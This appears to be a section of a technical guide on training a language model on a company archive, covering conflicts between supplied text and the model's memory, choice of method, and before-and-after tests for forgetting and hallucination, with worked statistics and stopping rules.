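Three 2026 papers report widely varying results on how well models use supplied text that contradicts their memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single supplied passage in 94–100% of cases, even when they were very certain of a different answer. In *TASK Memory*, Qwen3-14B scored 0.923 on a composite measure of how well models adopt supplied notes that contradict their memory, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.518. *MemoReason* found that all nine models tested were worse at extracting answers from a document when those answers had been altered, six of them significantly. Its results also hinted that models answer from memory when the document lacks the evidence, but this effect was not statistically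 significant.

Some of this variation probably comes from how the text presents the claim. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence false statements with fluent passages of about 120 tokens, the probability of the supplied answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) also reports that models almost always follow a coherent false passage. A full press release about Daly's appointment should therefore work better than a one-line note.

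Instruction tuning can make a model either more or less likely to give its memorised answer. Among the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, it made Qwen3 models give the memorised answer less often, by 12.7 points on average, and Ministral-3 models more often, by 20.9 points. A trainer therefore can't predict from the base model how the tuned version will use the archive. Memorised answers also tended to be more common for frequently mentioned countries, though only in 17 of the 31 models.

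Giving a model the wrong passage can be worse than giving it none. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 finding that, across six models, added passages overrode learned answers in more than 60% of cases, even when the passages were irrelevant. A model that reliably follows supplied text will also repeat any false claims in it.

Researchers can shift a model's preference between memory and the prompt without retraining it. Li and colleagues identify a few attention heads that consistently push answers towards one or the other, run the model once to record those heads' outputs, then run it again with scaled copies of the outputs added. They can't assign each head a fixed role, because two of the four heads that most affected answers with one-sentence claims had the opposite effect with coherent passages. The method in *TASK Memory* improved results by 43.0 points for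 Llama-3.1-8B but by 2.2 for Qwen3-14B, which already followed the notes. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cautions that steering a model through an internal representation doesn't prove that the unedited model uses that representation to choose between the two.

### Choosing a method

No experiment has shown how many contradictions make one method better than another, so this table is a judgement based on the evidence above. It covers projects in which the model must give facts from the archive. A project that only teaches a format can use known facts alone or freeze most of the weights.

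| How often the facts change | How many contradict the model | Retrieval possible? | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Few or many | Yes | Retrieval of dated documents, with no facts trained into the weights |
| Rarely | Many | Yes | Retrieval for the disputed facts; training only for background that the model lacks |
| Rarely | Few | Yes | Retrieval first; add continued pretraining if the model still misunderstands the documents |
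| Rarely | Few | No | Self-distillation from an early copy, with λ near 1 and a low learning rate |
| Rarely | Many | No | The same, but with a weaker penalty or none on disputed passages, which is untested |
| Often | Few or many | No | LoRA matrices retrained from the untouched base model at each update, with the date of the last update shown to users |

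## Testing the trained model for conflicts and hallucination

The trainer can find out how any training method changed the model's factual knowledge by asking it the same questions before and after training. The trainer should write the questions, reference answers and pass marks before training starts, because someone who chooses them afterwards can easily drop questions the new model gets wrong or pick the measure on which it scores best.

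### Five sets of questions

| Set | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the base model knew | What is the capital of Hungary? | Right answers that turn wrong |
| Facts taught | Who manages Brennick's small plant? | Wrong answers that turn right |
| Disputed facts, with and without a date | Who is Brennick's chief executive? Who was its chief executive in 2024? | "Daly" for the first question, "Novak" for the second |
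| Neighbours of disputed facts | In which city is Brennick's head office? | Right answers that turn wrong |
| Invented entities | Who runs Brennick's Kelmoor plant? (It has no such plant.) | Replies that give a name |

Many of these questions come from the sample of claims that the trainer sorted before training. The first set should also cover subjects outside the archive and include facts the model gets right only some of the time (SLiCK's MaybeKnown class), because models lose such facts more easily.

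If the trainer picks only questions that the base model answered correctly, some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and the score would fall on a second attempt even without any training. To avoid counting this drop as forgetting, the trainer can have the base model answer the questions twice, using the first round to select questions and the second as the baseline.

For the last set, Bang and colleagues made up names of animals, plants and medicines by mixing parts of real ones, then checked a reference list to make sure none existed. They also had language models invent businesses, products and events. A model that declines every question would get a perfect score on such a set, so the trainer should mix in questions about real but obscure plants and people.

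The trainer tests the base model and then each saved checkpoint on all five sets, using the same prompts and sampling settings each time. Checkpoints might be saved after every tenth of the run. A base model seldom declines to answer unless the prompt includes examples of doing so, so one or two of the solved examples should have the answer "I don't know".

### Why training loss and benchmark averages are not enough

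Training loss measures how well the model predicts the archive's text, most of which doesn't answer any question. In the updated-Wikipedia experiment, Mousavi and colleagues tracked each person and place separately. They found that models repeatedly learned facts about a person or place and then lost those facts in later passes, while the loss kept improving.

Average benchmark scores can hide losses behind gains, as they did in the web-page experiment, and a general benchmark contains no questions about Brennick.

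### Counting changed answers

Suppose the trainer asks 1,000 questions from the first set before and after training, with these invented results:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 770 | 90 | 860 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. The model lost 90 right answers, or 10.5% of those it had, and gained 60.

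McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 150 answers that changed. If training had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

z = (lost − gained) ÷ √(lost + gained) = (90 − 60) ÷ √150 = 2.45.

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time (1.8% by an exact binomial test), so the drop is probably real. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give about 6%, because that test doesn't account for the 850 questions on which nothing changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is −5.4 to −0.6 points.

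Questions from the same press release aren't independent, so the trainer should keep only one or analyse them as a group. The test covers only this training run. Öncel and colleagues instead compared average scores across six models with a paired t-test, which gave p-values of 0.031 for later events and 0.034 for earlier ones. This is evidence of a general tendency, but it doesn't show whether any one model improved.

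Some of the 90 losses may come from random variation. To estimate how many, the trainer can ask the base model the same questions twice at the same settings. If 40 answers are right in the first round and wrong in the second, training probably caused closer to 50 losses than 90.

### Knowledge and willingness to guess

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline. Training can change how often it declines without changing what it has stored, so the trainer needs to count all three outcomes. Published hallucination rates combine them differently. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses

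wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined),

which leaves out the questions the model got right. Bang and colleagues divide the wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. The choice can reverse a comparison, as two models from their test of short questions about Wikipedia show. The last column applies the Artificial Analysis formula to their results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
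|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 83.1% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 45% | 91% |

When they answer, the two models are wrong about equally often. When they don't have the right answer, Llama usually declines to answer, while GPT-4o nearly always guesses.

Hallucination rates still differ greatly among leading models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis' test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The current version drops questions that had become too easy. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate covers only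 the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so Astra's 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together. Of the two Gemini models, Carbon is more accurate than Argon but also more likely to guess. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly. Argon was outside the top three, so its net score was at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that implies it answered at most 48% correctly.

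Further training can have the same effect. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning on data in which every question has an answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 150 | 450 | 150 ÷ 600 = 25% | 25 |
| After | 480 | 320 | 200 | 320 ÷ 520 = 62% | 16 |

The model learned some facts, which raised accuracy by 8 points. It also learned to answer when it had no relevant facts stored, which more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Even if that number had stayed at 150, the rate would have risen to 29%, because it is calculated over the questions the model didn't get right, and there were fewer of those.

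Guessing can also fall sharply with little change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra lowered the rate from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for the model at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A rate is hard to interpret without its formula and the questions used, so a trainer should publish the three counts alongside it.

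### Recognising a fact without producing it

A model may agree that Colm Daly runs Brennick, or pick his name from a list, and still fail to name him when asked who runs it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this gap by teaching 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each fact. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to produce the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one.

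All the models learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it did not show when this gap opened or closed. When the team continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. A multiple-choice test, which measures recognition, would therefore overstate both how much a model has learned from the archive and how much old knowledge it can still use.

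In the third stage, which produced the most relevant result for Brennick, the team replaced the original answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models gave the new answer when asked to produce one, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to confirm one. The training text contained no statement that the old answer no longer applied, and news reports often leave this out too.

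Larger commercial models showed a milder form of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song held a certain place in the US singles chart in a certain week. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

The trainer should therefore ask for disputed answers in both forms. An open question tests what users will see. Three yes-or-no questions can then test for a leftover answer: whether Daly is chief executive, whether Novak is, and whether some plausible third person is. A model that accepts Daly and Novak but rejects the third name has probably kept both answers. If it accepts all three, it may simply tend to agree. (The invented facts appeared in short, explicit sentences, so the gap may differ for facts that a model learns from long reports.)

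The set of questions about invented entities should also include yes-or-no questions. When Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Nano on poorly covered subjects, it declined to answer most open questions but didn't decline when asked to confirm an answer to the same questions.

### Checks on the test itself

Rewording a question can change the model's answer as much as training does, so each important question needs several wordings, chosen in advance. The trainer can count a question as correct if the model answers most of its wordings correctly, and report separately how often the answers differ between wordings. If they differ more often after training, conflicting information stored in the model is a likely cause.

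Graders also make mistakes. Bang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge and checked a sample of its decisions. The judge was right 95.56% of the time about whether an answer was correct, and 96.67% of the time about whether the tested model had declined to answer. A model also wrote the reference answers, 97.2% of which were correct.

Errors at that rate could hide the changes a trainer is looking for. If the judge made independent mistakes on 4.44% of answers in each round, about 85 of 1,000 questions would appear to change even if no answer did. Giving identical answers the same grade removes much of this noise. In the paired example, a person could then read the 150 changed answers instead of all 2,000, without knowing which model wrote which. Also checking some unchanged answers would catch mistakes that the judge made in both rounds.

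Another risk is that the test questions, or close copies, appear in the training data. The trainer also can't test for forgetting with known facts that were used for replay. Before training, the trainer can search the prepared data for the wording of every question and for the facts behind the first set, then replace any questions that match. For the taught facts, only the questions need to be new, because the training text has to contain the answers.

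Bang and colleagues reduced this risk by generating 5,000 new questions for each evaluation. Scores varied by a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on average over three runs, so new questions need not make results unstable. But paired counting requires the same questions in both rounds, so a trainer can write two sets at the start, use one throughout the run and leave the other unused until the end. Artificial Analysis made a similar check by comparing scores on public and private questions. Across 86 models, the net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, which gives no sign that models had memorised the public questions.

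### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

The trainer can look for the cause of each failure in this order:

1. Read the source passage and the reference answer. If the passage is wrong, undated or ambiguous, the problem may be in the data.
2. Put a correct, dated passage in the prompt and ask again. If the model is still wrong, the question may be unclear, the grader may have erred, or the model may be ignoring the passage in favour of a stored answer.
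3. Look up what the base model and earlier checkpoints answered. If one of them was reliably right, the model has lost the fact or can no longer retrieve it.
4. Ask with a date, in other words and in yes-or-no form. If two rival answers keep appearing, the model has probably stored both.
5. If no checkpoint could produce or recognise the answer, the model probably never learned it.

| Cause | Example | Remedy to try first |
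|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No checkpoint names Ines Varga as plant manager | More passages in varied wording, or retrieval |
| Lost knowledge | The base model gave Ghent as the head office, but the trained model gives another city | An earlier checkpoint, a lower learning rate, more replay or self-distillation |
| Stored conflict | "Novak" without a date, "Daly" with one | Dated passages stating that Daly replaced Novak, or retrieval |
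| Bad source text | The model repeats a misprint from the archive | Correct every copy, then retrain from the base model |

If the model succeeds at the second step, it can read the answer, so the failure lies in what it learned or can recall. The earlier checkpoints help show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and then lost it, which this step alone can't determine.

If the model no longer produces an old fact but still recognises it, some trace of it probably remains in the weights. A short final stage of training on other known facts may restore access to it, as KnownPatch did in question-and-answer experiments. The trainer should test this on a copy of the model, since recognition can also come from a lucky guess or from the name looking plausible.

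Answers about the Kelmoor plant need a different fix because the model has no fact to learn or recover. The trainer can add examples of declining to answer questions about unknown plants, then check that the model still answers questions about real ones.

Tracing a random sample of 50 failures from each set is enough to find the most common cause, which the trainer can fix before the next run. Checking every failure this way would take too long.

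### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule has to weigh new facts against lost ones, and the right balance depends on the model's use. A support assistant that answers only questions about Brennick can lose more general knowledge than one that also writes market reports. One possible rule, with invented limits, is:

1. A checkpoint qualifies if its accuracy has fallen by no more than 2 points on the known facts and on the neighbours, and if it gives names for invented entities no more than 5 points more often than the base model.
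2. Among the checkpoints that qualify, keep the one with the most right answers on taught and disputed facts.
3. Stop the run when two checkpoints in a row fail to qualify, or when the score on taught and disputed facts hasn't risen for three.

The checkpoint in the paired example would fail because it lost 3 points on known facts. But a checkpoint that lost 1 point wouldn't necessarily be safe. If 100 of 1,000 answers change, the margin of error on the net change is about ±2 points, so the true loss could be 3 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. A trainer who needs firm evidence can require the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit, and use enough questions to make the interval that narrow.

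Repeated testing also produces false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold and ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40%, though it is lower in practice because neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers. Waiting for two failures in a row reduces false alarms and allows for temporary drops like those some models recovered from in earlier experiments.

The checkpoint that scores best on the working questions probably leads partly by luck. The trainer should therefore test that checkpoint and the base model once on the sealed set, and apply the same limits. If the checkpoint fails, testing the others on the sealed set until one passes would again select partly for luck. It is safer to keep using the base model, with retrieval if possible, and write a new sealed set for the next run.
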